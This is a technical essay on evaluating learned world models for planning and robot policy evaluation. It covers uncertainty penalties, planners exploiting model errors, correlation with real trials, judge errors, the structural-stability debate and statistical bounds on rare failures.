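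Lin and colleagues trained policies on rollouts of complete episodes, up to 1,000 steps long, for simulated hopping, running and walking robots. The average normalised score over 12 tasks was 87.6. The previous version of the model scored 81.0 with short rollouts but 56.4 with complete episodes, and MOPO, an older method, fell from 70.3 to 36.5. Lin and colleagues also penalised uncertain predictions, so the results may not be due to the model's accuracy alone.

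### Penalties for uncertainty

MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is unsure:

$$\tilde r=r-\beta u$$

Here $u$ is usually the disagreement among several trained networks, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied this penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With $\beta$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With $\beta$ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still. Setting $\beta$ to 1 worked. The method also produced a policy, trained only on recorded data, that made the real robot walk.

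Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the released model and found that the disagreement ranks errors well but badly understates their size. A hundred steps into a rollout, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, but only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated estimate.

The understatement grows with the length of the rollout, so a single larger $\beta$ cannot correct it at every step. To cover 68 per cent of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A penalty with the right weight for the first step is therefore nearly five times too weak at the hundredth. This happens partly because the released code feeds the networks' average prediction back to all of them, which keeps their predictions from diverging. Letting each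 network continue from its own predictions raised the coverage from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

Penalising disagreement also doesn't correct errors that all the networks share. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, and success rose from 39 to 61 per cent, whereas correcting the data raised it to 82 per cent. The penalty probably helped less because networks trained on the same faulty positions make the same mistake.

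### Staying near the data

The simplest way to keep plans close to the training data is to limit each action to the range found there. This helped Tian and colleagues on the Wall task but not on their other tasks, because actions within that range can still form a sequence that the model mispredicts.

They had more success with a consistency check. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that estimate. The table gives the share of problems solved by a single CEM plan, without replanning.

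| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Three times as many samples | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Twice as many rounds | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Early stopping, tuned on other problems | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Actions kept in range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Consistency check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The check brought no significant gain in combinations where the planner had rarely lost a solution, and in one of them success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

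Jia and colleagues went further and did not use the model to choose the actions. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they averaged the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the task, and executed the average. This solved 127 tasks, while using the model to choose among the same 30 sequences solved at most 87. But the method needs many demonstrations and the target position of the robot's hand, and without that position it solved 13.

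A model can also be more useful for judging plans proposed by other means than for searching for plans itself. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that a fixed model could tell good proposals from bad ones even when its ranking of plans from its own gradient search was uninformative. All these methods share a drawback that *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, points out. An agent that stays where the model is reliable gives up any improvement that lies beyond the data.

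### Retraining on the states the planner reaches

Another remedy is to collect the missing data. The developer runs the planner, records what really happens, and adds the results to the training set. This process is repeated because the retrained model will have new errors that the planner can exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this with plans from a gradient-based planner, and *SAFER* refits its model on the states its planner reaches.

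Retraining requires real trials or a trusted simulator, and it can make a model worse for training policies. Singh continued training the ANYmal model on data from a separate physics simulator, then trained policies inside 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted that simulator better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Twenty training steps at the original learning rate were enough to make the model unsuitable for training policies. These results may not carry over to other systems, because they come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, in a physics simulator that Singh built by hand. But they show that a developer should test the policy again after every update, even if the predictions have improved.

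### Gradients through long rollouts

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can compute how the final state depends on the first action and improve the action by small steps. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product of Jacobians along the rollout:

$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial a_0}=J_{T-1}J_{T-2}\cdots J_1\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

The same product determines how fast nearby trajectories separate, so in a chaotic system it grows like $e^{\lambda T}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For the Lorenz system, it reaches about 8,600 after 10 time units and 74 million after 20. The product shrinks along contracting directions, so early actions seem to have no effect.

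These gradients are correct but useless for planning. Suppose the state follows the doubling map for 20 steps and the final reward is $\sin 2\pi x$. If the start is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, a small push does not change the average reward, but the gradient along a single rollout can be as large as 6.6 million in either direction. Reducing the standard error of the average gradient to 1 would take about 20 trillion rollouts.

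Most planners avoid the problem by not using gradients. CEM and MPPI use only the predicted cost of each sampled plan. MPPI averages the samples, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. Both methods become less effective as the horizon and the number of action variables grow. Other planners use gradients but stop after a few steps and rely on a value estimate for the rest.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, break the rollout apart instead. Their planner adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, and penalises any mismatch between neighbouring steps:

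$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|F(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $F$ is the model's step, the first state is the real one and the last is the goal. Each term involves only one step, so no long product appears. But this gave the planner a new way to exploit the model. From states far from the goal, a tiny change to the state, too small to matter in reality, was enough for the model to predict arrival in a single step. Psenka and colleagues therefore block the gradients with respect to the state that goes into the model and keep those with respect to the action. They also add noise to the intermediate states, and now and then take a small gradient step through the full rollout. They report success rates up to 10 percentage points higher than those of existing planners, in less than half the computing time.

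Planners that don't use gradients can still exploit model errors, as Tian and colleagues found with both CEM and MPPI. The gradient-based planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* overestimated their returns by about as much as the sampling-based ones did.

### Running the test

To find out whether a planner exploits its model, the evaluator varies the amount of search and reports success in the real environment beside success in the model:

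1. Choose at least 50 starting situations that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Run the planner on each with several amounts of search, for example a tenth of the usual amount, the usual amount, and four times as much.
3. Execute every resulting plan in the real environment, or in a trusted simulator if real trials are too dangerous. Record the predicted and the realised return.
4. Repeat with replanning switched on, using the agent's real interval between observations. Replanning can hide how often a single plan fails, and the single plan is what counts before an irreversible action.
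5. Where a working solution is known, score it with the model and compare it with the planner's choice.
6. Plot both returns against the amount of search. If the predicted return rises while the realised return falls, the planner is exploiting the model.
7. Choose the amount of search that gave the best realised return, and measure it again on new situations, because picking the best of several results overrates it too.

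With 50 situations, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Using the same situations at every level of search makes it possible to detect smaller differences.

The balloon's designers can run the same test on their tuning. They use the model to pick the best of 10 threshold settings, the best of 100 and the best of 1,000, then run all three picks in a physics-based simulator. If the predicted hours in range rise with each larger search but the simulated hours do not, they should stop at the smaller number of settings. Checking the result with real flights is much slower. If the hours in range vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 200, measuring the average for one setting with a standard error of 50 hours takes 16 three-month flights.

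## Checking the model's ranking of policies against real trials

The most direct test of a model, short of relying on it, is to run several policies in both the model and the real environment, then compare their success rates and rankings. Nearly all the evidence from such tests comes from robotics, where real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier robot study that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

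### Running the test

1. Choose policies that played no part in training the model. Include some that are close in quality and some that fail in different ways. A balloon rule that drains the battery and one that vents too much gas test different parts of the model.
2. Record the starting states of the real trials and start the model from the same ones.
3. Let each policy react to what the model generates, instead of replaying logged actions.
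4. Fix the time limit and the definition of success in advance, and use the same judge for real and simulated trials. Check the judge against human labels on both.
5. Run enough real trials to tell the policies apart.
6. Compare the success rates, the order, and the loss from following the model's choice.

The number of policies matters because a short list is easy to rank correctly by luck. A model that ranks at random gets three policies in the right order one time in six, four one time in 24, and eight one time in 40,320.

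A success rate $R$ measured over $n$ trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For a rate near one half, 50 real trials give a standard error of 0.07. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of 0.10, so the measured rates must differ by about 0.2 to distinguish the two policies. If the true difference is exactly 0.2, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time. A true difference of 0.28 gives a four-in-five chance of detection. Separating two policies that differ by 0.05 takes about 800 trials of each. Using the same starts for both policies reduces the differences and trial counts needed if the policies tend to fail from the same starts, as with matched branches.

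Simulated trials are easy to run, so the number of real trials usually limits how precise the comparison can be. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used 5 real rollouts and 11 simulated ones for each task and policy. A pass rate estimated from 5 trials has a standard error of up to 0.22. The study scored partial progress instead, which varies less, but 5 trials are still few.

### Four measures of agreement

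Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its rate in the model, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ over $N$ policies. The correlation coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 if the policies' predicted and real scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' predicted and real ranks. The success rate lost by choosing the wrong policy is the real success rate of the best policy minus the real success rate of the policy the model ranks first.

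Robot researchers also use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, define it as

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, this metric takes the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any other policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies.

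Suppose four policies have the following success rates:

| Policy | Real trials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The correlation is high, at 0.95, but the model ranks B first, and choosing B gives a real success rate 20 percentage points below that of the best policy. The rank correlation is 0.80 and the MMRV is 0.10.

The correlation is high despite the mistake at the top of the ranking, because the two good policies are easy to separate from the two bad ones. It is also unaffected by errors in level and scale. A model that halved every success rate would have a correlation of exactly 1, but a designer who needs a policy that works nine times in ten could not use its predicted rates. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping two nearly equal policies counts as much as swapping two very different ones.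 The loss from following the model's choice depends only on the policy it ranks first and can be zero by luck. The MMRV weights each ranking mistake by the gap in real performance, but noise in the real trials can make it positive even for a perfect model.

The correlation depends as much on the choice of policies as on the quality of the model. Even if the model's success rates are exactly right, measuring each real rate from 50 trials adds noise. If the true rates average one half and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected correlation is about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it is about 0.82, because noise makes up more of the variation in the measured rates. An evaluator can therefore raise the correlation by adding a few policies that almost always fail. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 on a cube-lifting task, but its policies were versions of a single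 policy, saved every 250 rounds of training until it stopped improving. Telling an early version from a finished one is much easier than choosing between two finished designs. The reference was also a physics simulator rather than real trials.

### What the robot studies compared

The robot studies mostly use video models, which predict camera images from past images and the robot's actions. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, and the video model uses that action to generate the next ones. A judge, usually a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text), then labels the video by whether the robot completed its task.

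In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues start each rollout from one image of a real scene. They report that success rates in the model correlate highly with real ones, and that the model preserves the ranking of policies across versions, sizes and training stages. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 real trials of four policies on a two-armed robot. Tseng and colleagues first compared their model with a simulator, which let them test many policies without robot trials, and then with a real arm. In *dWorldEval*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made actions more central to the model's input and had the model predict the robot's progress along with the images.

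Two of the newest studies are much larger. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts and compared the results with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robot trials in many settings. Ma and colleagues built the WMBench benchmark from 2,989 recorded real trajectories and used it to compare seven video models.

| System | Reference | Policies compared | Length of rollout | Agreement |
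|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | Published real success rates on 17 tasks | 3 | 40 frames | High correlation |
| WorldEval | Real robot, 40 rollouts per task | 4 | Model trained on 81-frame clips | $r=0.94$, averaged over three tasks |
| Tseng and colleagues, simulated arm | Simulator, 4 tasks | Two designs at several stages of training | Up to 700 steps | $r$ from 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Tseng and colleagues, real arm | Real robot, 4 lifting tasks | 3 | Short lifts | Positive correlation |
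| dWorldEval | Real robot, 5 tasks, 30 episodes each | Several designs | About 20 to 60 predicted frames | $r=0.92$ |
| RoboWorld | RoboArena | 8 | 30 seconds | $r=0.989$, rank correlation 0.970 |
| GigaWorld-1 | Real robot, 4 tasks | Results by task, not by policy | About 20 to 30 segments | Closer to real success rates than three rival models |

RoboWorld provides the strongest evidence that a learned model can rank policies. Its ranking of eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the real trials, equivalent to swapping one pair of neighbours, and agreement rose as Jeon and colleagues added trials. All the rollouts took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, a company study, found a correlation of 0.95 over eight policies on scenes from the same benchmark, RoboArena. About ten people graded each of its 1,450 rollouts, so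 the agreement does not depend on an automated judge. Both studies rely on RoboArena's real trials, and a ranking averaged over many scenes can be right even when the order on a particular task is wrong.

The smaller comparisons are weaker evidence. If a model's scores were unrelated to real performance, the correlation over four policies would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it would exceed 0.9 about one time in twenty. WorldEval's three tasks gave correlations of 0.958, 0.887 and 0.980, which are hard to attribute to chance, but all three tasks used the same four policies, so the results are not independent. A conventional simulator averaged only 0.41 on the same tasks.

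WorldEval is also unusual in taking as input the internal signals from which the policy computes the robot's actions, rather than the actions themselves. Tseng and colleagues object that this limits its use on new policies. The signals may also identify the policy, in which case the video model could learn which policies tend to succeed without learning what their actions do.

With three policies, a correlation between the model's results and real trials can come almost entirely from differences between tasks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeated the WorldGym test in five video models, computed correlations across the 17 tasks for each policy and across all 51 policy-task pairs. A model that reflects only that closing a drawer is easier than lifting a pot can do well on either measure without ranking any two policies correctly. Ranking the policies within each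 task, or averaging each policy's results over the tasks before ranking, avoids this problem.

### WMBench ranks models, not policies

*GigaWorld-1* reports more than 324,000 rollouts, each a short segment. A complete episode is a chain of 20 to 30 segments, so there were about 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. They came from entries by more than 100 teams in a public competition. Human annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3. They gave at least 2 if it ended in the same success or failure as the real trial, and 3 if the video was also realistic.

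Ma and colleagues define their target as the correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies, checkpoints, tasks or conditions. For policies acting inside the model, they report results by task and subtask, such as grasping a banana and then placing it in a basket. The final model's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competition entries, two of which tended to predict success too often. This is evidence that the model captures which steps are hard, but it does not test whether the model ranks the better of two policies higher.

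The paper's headline improvement of 14.9 per cent is the new model's gain over the best general-purpose model on an average of six measures of the generated video, including image quality, aesthetic quality and how closely the arm follows its real path. This comparison doesn't check the model's ranking of policies against real trials either.

WMBench is more useful for choosing what to measure. Ma and colleagues compared automatic video scores with human scores across the competition entries. Object consistency from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88 with the human score, while background consistency had a correlation of −0.45. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly consistent background, even if the robot should be moving.

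Reka's *WorldModelGym*, which presents a benchmark for the behavioural fidelity of world models, makes a similar criticism. Reka argues that scores for visual quality and plausibility never compare the video with what the real environment did in response to the same actions, and that tests based on planning success work only for models that supply a cost function. A ranking test avoids both problems, because it compares the model's results with those of real trials and needs only a model that takes actions and returns observations.

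### When failures turn into successes

Developers train most robot video models on demonstrations by skilled operators, who rarely fail. The training data therefore includes many examples of a gripper closing on a cup and lifting it, but few of a gripper missing it. When Li and colleagues gave several models the actions of a missed grasp, the WorldGym model generated a successful pickup, and the WorldEval model generated objects that did not exist. Tseng and colleagues saw an eggplant appear in the gripper in a generated video.

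If the model turns a share $h$ of failures into successes, a policy with real success rate $R$ scores

$$S=R+h(1-R)$$

If $h$ is the same for every policy, the model still ranks the policies correctly, but the gaps between their scores shrink. But $h$ depends on how a policy fails. Suppose one policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise stops well short of the object, a failure the model shows as a success one time in ten ($h = 0.1$). Another succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise narrowly misses its grasp, which the model shows as a success eight times in ten ($h = 0.8$). The first policy scores 0.64 in the model and the second scores 0.88, so the worse policy ranks higher. A test on policies that all fail in the same way could not have revealed this error.

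An early version of WorldGym shows how large the effect can be. Across four groups of tasks, a robot policy succeeded on average 67 per cent of the time in the LIBERO simulator and 42 per cent in the model. With a small amount of random noise added to its actions, the same policy succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the simulator but 50 per cent in the model. The 50 per cent figure has a standard error of 15 points, so the noisy policy's higher score in the model could be chance, but the model's scores clearly did not reflect the steep drop in the simulator. The model still ranked three noisy versions of the policy correctly, because more noise lowered the score in both the simulator and the model.

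Adding failures to the training data helps the model rank policies. Tseng and colleagues trained one model on human demonstrations alone and another on demonstrations plus rollouts by policies of mixed quality, which they excluded from the test policies. On a task that requires fitting a nut over a rod, the rollouts raised the correlation from 0.505 to 0.847. On an easy lifting task, the correlation rose only from 0.856 to 0.879, but the MMRV fell from 0.222 to 0.015, so most of the improvement was not visible in the correlation.

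### When the model ignores the actions

A video model can also produce a plausible continuation that has little to do with the robot's commands. All policies then get similar scores, and the order among them is mostly noise. Ma and colleagues found that supplying the actions through cross-attention, a common method, barely improved how well the arm followed its real path. The score was 0.162, compared with 0.158 for a model that received no actions. Drawing the planned motion as an image aligned with the camera view raised it to 0.353.

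The way a policy's actions are represented as input to the world model can reverse the model's ranking of policies. In WorldEval, using the policy's internal signals gave a correlation of 0.939 with real trials. Two methods of converting the actions into discrete codes gave correlations of −0.333 and −0.862.

To check whether the model's predictions depend on the actions it is given, the evaluator replaces those actions with ones from other episodes and measures how much the predictions worsen. In dWorldEval, replacing all the actions roughly doubled the error in predicted changes between images, from 0.324 to 0.697. As Li and colleagues replaced a larger share of the actions, the correlation between the model's estimates and real success rates also fell.

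Another check runs a sequence of actions and then reverses it, which should return the scene to its starting state. After 20 steps in each direction, the full dWorldEval model's final image differed from the first by 0.24 on a standard scale of visual difference, compared with 0.41 for a version without memory. The version without memory also ranked policies less well. This check works only for actions that can be undone.

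### Errors of the judge

Tseng and colleagues report that vision-language models often judge success correctly in only 65 to 80 per cent of cases. Let $a$ be the share of true successes that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. A policy that succeeds at a rate $S$ in the model then receives the score

$$b+(a-b)\,S$$

Let $a$ be the fraction of successful rollouts that the judge marks as successes, and $b$ the fraction of failed rollouts that it marks as successes. A judge that is right 75 per cent of the time on both successes and failures has $a-b=0.5$. If two policies' true success rates differ by 0.2, their judged success rates differ by only 0.1, and distinguishing them takes about four times as many rollouts as with a perfect judge. More rollouts do not help if $a$ and $b$ differ between policies, for instance because one policy often leaves the object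 half out of view.

Repeated judgments help less than they appear to. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes the WorldGym procedure, in which the judge scores each rollout five times and the majority decides. If the errors were independent, five votes would raise 75 per cent accuracy to about 90 per cent. But the same network watches the same video each time, so it may repeat its mistake. The released WorldGym code also gives the judge only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout, which may not show whether the gripper carried an object or the object jumped.

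*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* kept WorldGym's instructions but replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, so a difference between its scores and the original ones could come from the judge as well as from the video models.

A judge trained for the task can do better than an unadapted one. Ma and colleagues adapted an open model to their four-level scale, and it gave the same score as humans on 87.8 per cent of more than 5,000 videos. Agreement corrected for chance was lower, at 0.73. An unadapted judge's ratings of contact physics correlated slightly negatively with the human scores.

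RoboWorld's judge scores progress from 0 to 5 and is meant to separate the policy's mistakes from the video model's. It checks the wrist camera's view for impossible events and assesses progress from the fixed cameras. If a policy picks up the right object and the object then vanishes, the policy keeps credit for the pickup. This is sensible for ranking policies, but the near-perfect correlation therefore reflects the model and judge together. A planner that used the same video model without such a judge would treat the object's disappearance as real.

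### Policies the model already knows

A policy trained on the same recordings as the model mostly visits states like those in the recordings, so it tests the model where the model is most accurate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a controller that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the model. The balloon's designers would run this risk if they confirmed the model's ranking of five variants of the reactive rule and then trusted its ranking of the rule that waits.

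The designers can measure the problem by splitting the policies into two groups, those that resemble the controllers that produced the training data and those that don't. If the model ranks the first group well and the second badly, the designers should trust it only for small changes to controllers they have already flown.

### From tabletops to long horizons

In most of these tasks, one or two robot arms move a few objects for less than a minute. Small errors matter at contact, but between contacts the motion is rarely chaotic, and the policy keeps correcting the arm's position. The studies compare success rates without measuring each task's prediction horizon, so it is unclear whether the models ranked the policies accurately even though exact prediction had failed, or because it had not yet failed.

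Within this range, policies already seem harder to rank on longer tasks. In the simulated tests by Tseng and colleagues, the correlation fell only from 0.88 on the shortest task to 0.83 on a 700-step task, but the MMRV rose from 0.015 to 0.217. This means that on the long task, the typical policy was ranked in the wrong order with another whose real success rate differed by about 22 percentage points. That task also requires more precision, so length may not be the only cause.

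Which rule is better for the balloon may depend on the length of the flight. The reactive rule could keep the balloon in range for more hours in the first two weeks but then run short of power, and the rule that waits could overtake it in the third month. A model could therefore rank the rules correctly on two-week flights even if it is wrong about the battery.

Testing the rules on full flights is expensive. Flying each rule 16 times measures its average hours in range with a standard error of 50 hours, which is enough to separate two rules only if they differ by at least about 140 hours. Ranking six rules this way takes 96 three-month flights. The designers could run most of these flights in a physics-based simulator, but that would test whether the model agrees with the simulator, and they would still need some real flights to check whether the simulator ranks the rules correctly.

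## Deciding what an agent may be trusted to do

A model rarely passes every test. The balloon's designers might find that their model forecasts the wind well for two days and ranks variants of the reactive rule correctly, but wrongly estimates how well the rule that waits performs. They could then use it to plan the next few hours of a flight, but not to choose between the two rules.

In *Model Evaluation*, Parker sets out the principle of adequacy for purpose, which is that people should assess a model by how fit it is for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists working this way with the models in CMIP6, an international comparison. They gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but did not do this when estimating some other quantities.

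This principle is hard to apply. In the handbook chapter *Model Evaluation*, Parker lists obstacles such as scarce observations, opaque models, and tests that can judge a model only as a whole. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that the approach can fail when different people produce and use the data. Wallis's example comes from microbiome research, but the same problem arises when one company trains a world model and another uses it to control machinery. The first company does not know what the model will be used for, so the second has to test it.

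Yu and colleagues suggest that developers declare a "decision contract" before any evaluation, listing the tasks, the kind of policy, the available actions, the time horizon and the use. Any permission given to an agent needs to specify the same five things.

### What a published result supports

Yu and colleagues also arrange the tests in the literature on a ladder, according to how directly each bears on decisions:

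- L0: the output looks realistic.
- L1: it matches recorded futures held back from training.
- L2: it fits the instruction and the scene.
- L3: it obeys everyday physics.
- L4: changing the action changes the outcome correctly.
- L5: the model predicts reward or success correctly.
- L6: it ranks policies in the right order.
- L7: using the model improves decisions.

The first four levels test only the model's output, and a model can pass them even if its predictions don't depend on the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues find that papers often use such results to support claims about decisions. For example, the benchmarks PBench and WorldModelBench test the quality and physical plausibility of generated video, but a high score on them doesn't establish that a model can evaluate a policy.

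Other papers test the top level of the ladder but few of the levels in between. World4RL and VLA-RFT, which improve robot policies inside a world model, report the final success rate but examine the model mainly by comparing images. A higher success rate could therefore come from the reward model, the optimiser or the choice of data rather than the world model. Studies that rank robot policies mostly stop at L6. They use fixed policies, but an optimiser can move a policy into states that none of those policies visited.

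Yu and colleagues propose a score that falls to zero if the model fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that attractive video cannot make up for poor control. The score is sensible for ranking models, but it does not settle how much to entrust to one, because the ladder orders evidence by its relevance to decisions, regardless of what is at stake. For example, a policy can pass at L7 by raising average income while doubling the chance of a dam failure. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses also need worst-case tests.

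### Evidence for four kinds of decision

| Decision | What the model must get right | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, with a new observation soon after | The effects of each available action until that observation | Errors within tolerance over that time, correct responses to randomised actions, and real results that do not worsen as the planner searches more | A match with recorded futures under the old policy |
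| Average performance of one policy | The states that this policy visits, and the rewards there | Long-run statistics and average reward that match real trials of the policy or a close relative | The same match under a very different policy |
| Choice between policies | The difference between their values | A correct ranking of unfamiliar policies that differ as much as the candidates do | A high correlation over policies that are easy to tell apart |
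| Avoidance of a rare disaster | The worst outcomes that the world can produce | Enough trials without a failure, or a well-supported limit on outcomes together with a fallback | Good averages, or a million trials inside the same model |

### Can a slightly wrong model give useful probabilities?

Many of an agent's permissions depend on a probability, such as the chance of a flood next week. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that even a tiny error in a nonlinear model's equations can make its probabilities worse than useless.

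Their example is a pond in which $x$ is the density of fish as a share of the maximum. A forecaster believes that next week's density will be $y=4x(1-x)$. The true value is

$$x_{t+1}=y-0.02\,y(1-y),\qquad y=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

(Frigg and colleagues write the same equation as a quartic in $x$.) The forecaster's model is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single week.

Frigg and colleagues ran the model and the true equation from the same 1,024 closely spaced starts. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after four weeks and hardly at all after eight. They repeated this for 2,048 sets of starts. The eight-week probabilities agreed in only about a quarter of the sets, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first set.

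The forecaster then opens a casino and sets odds from the four-week forecasts, which looked good. The gamblers know no more than the house does. Each casino starts with £1 million, and in 2,048 repetitions every one goes bankrupt within about 40 rounds.

Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system has the same motion after a continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Mathematicians have shown that many systems lack this property, so Frigg and colleagues want anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model to show first that it is structurally stable. They concede that they know of no rigorous proof linking structural instability to bad probabilities.

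Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that the theorems do not support the conclusion. A single dissimilar neighbour is enough to make a system structurally unstable. The definition doesn't measure how large the errors become, how soon, or how many neighbours produce them. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable and that astronomers predict it very well.

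The pond example supports them. In the coordinate $\theta$ defined by $x=\sin^2(\pi\theta/2)$, the forecaster's model is exactly the tent map, and the true equation is the tent map followed by a shift of at most 0.0032. Both stretch every small interval by a factor close to 2, so a change of coordinates turns one motion into the other, and the example isn't a case of structural instability. Each true trajectory also has a model trajectory that stays within about 0.005 of it forever, for the same reason as with the doubling map.

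The casino fails because of ordinary error growth. Differences double each week on average, so weekly errors of 0.005 can add up to $0.005\,(2^8-1)$ by week eight, which is more than the whole range of $x$. The starting points were so close together that each forecast was still narrow when it reached the wrong place. Adding a random error of up to 0.005 to every simulated week partly fixes this. The forecast then covers the outcomes that the true equation can produce, though its probabilities still won't be exact.

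The model's forecasts are good again in the far future. The shift changes the stretching by at most 1 per cent, so the model's long-run frequency for any density range is correct to within about 1 per cent of its value. A casino that took bets only on distant weeks could cover the error with a small margin. Frigg and colleagues noticed that the forecasts converge, but correctly warned that other pairs of similar systems may have different long-run distributions. For example, the long-run averages of the map $x\mapsto rx(1-x)$ can change abruptly with $r$.

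Nabergall and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that a small one-step error does not make two models similar, because one can mix a little of any function into a model and keep the error small. This is a fair general warning, but the pond's two equations are also close by stricter measures, with slopes that never differ by more than 2 per cent. The difference between them looks large in the paper's plot, which runs from $x=-2$ to $x=3$, but $x$ is the density of fish and always stays between 0 and 1. The paper's formula for the difference also contains a small mistake, since it peaks at $x=0.5$, where the two equations agree, though its maximum value is correct.

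Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate their claim as a conditional. If a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, they argue, errors in its structure limit its probability forecasts in principle. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides agree structural error can do real harm and disagree mainly about how often it does. Nabergall and colleagues themselves cite the forecasts of Hurricane Sandy. Seven to ten days ahead, the European ensemble predicted the landfall near New York very accurately, while the American one predicted that the storm would go out to sea.

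Lam requires only that a model's predictions be stable enough for the purpose. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a teaching guide, traces this requirement to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that a model's conclusions should remain approximately correct when its assumptions are only approximately true.

The pond example implies that an evaluator has to check a learned simulator's reliability at every range the agent will use. Nabergall and colleagues are right that nobody should presume failure without evidence. They reassure readers partly by saying that harmful errors may be unusual, but this is less reassuring when a planner searches thousands of plans, because the search can find unusual errors.

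Frigg and colleagues also offer a crude protection, in which the casino shortens its odds by treating no event as less likely than some floor. With a floor of 0.05, two of the nine gamblers still made money. With 0.1 one did, and with 0.2 none did. An agent could use such a floor for harmful events, but with a floor of 0.05 it would take every precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the possible loss, however unlikely the harm.

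### Disasters too rare to test

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs in $n$ trials, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials. If a dam has not overflowed in forty years, we can conclude only that the annual risk is below about 7 per cent.

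Splitting the risk into stages can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose overflow is possible only in floods that come once a century on average. If the agent handles 300 such floods without a failure, its failure rate in them is at most about 1 in 100, so the annual risk is at most about 1 in 10,000. No river has 300 such floods on record, so the trials have to run in a simulator, and their results depend on how well it represents floods larger than those in its training data.

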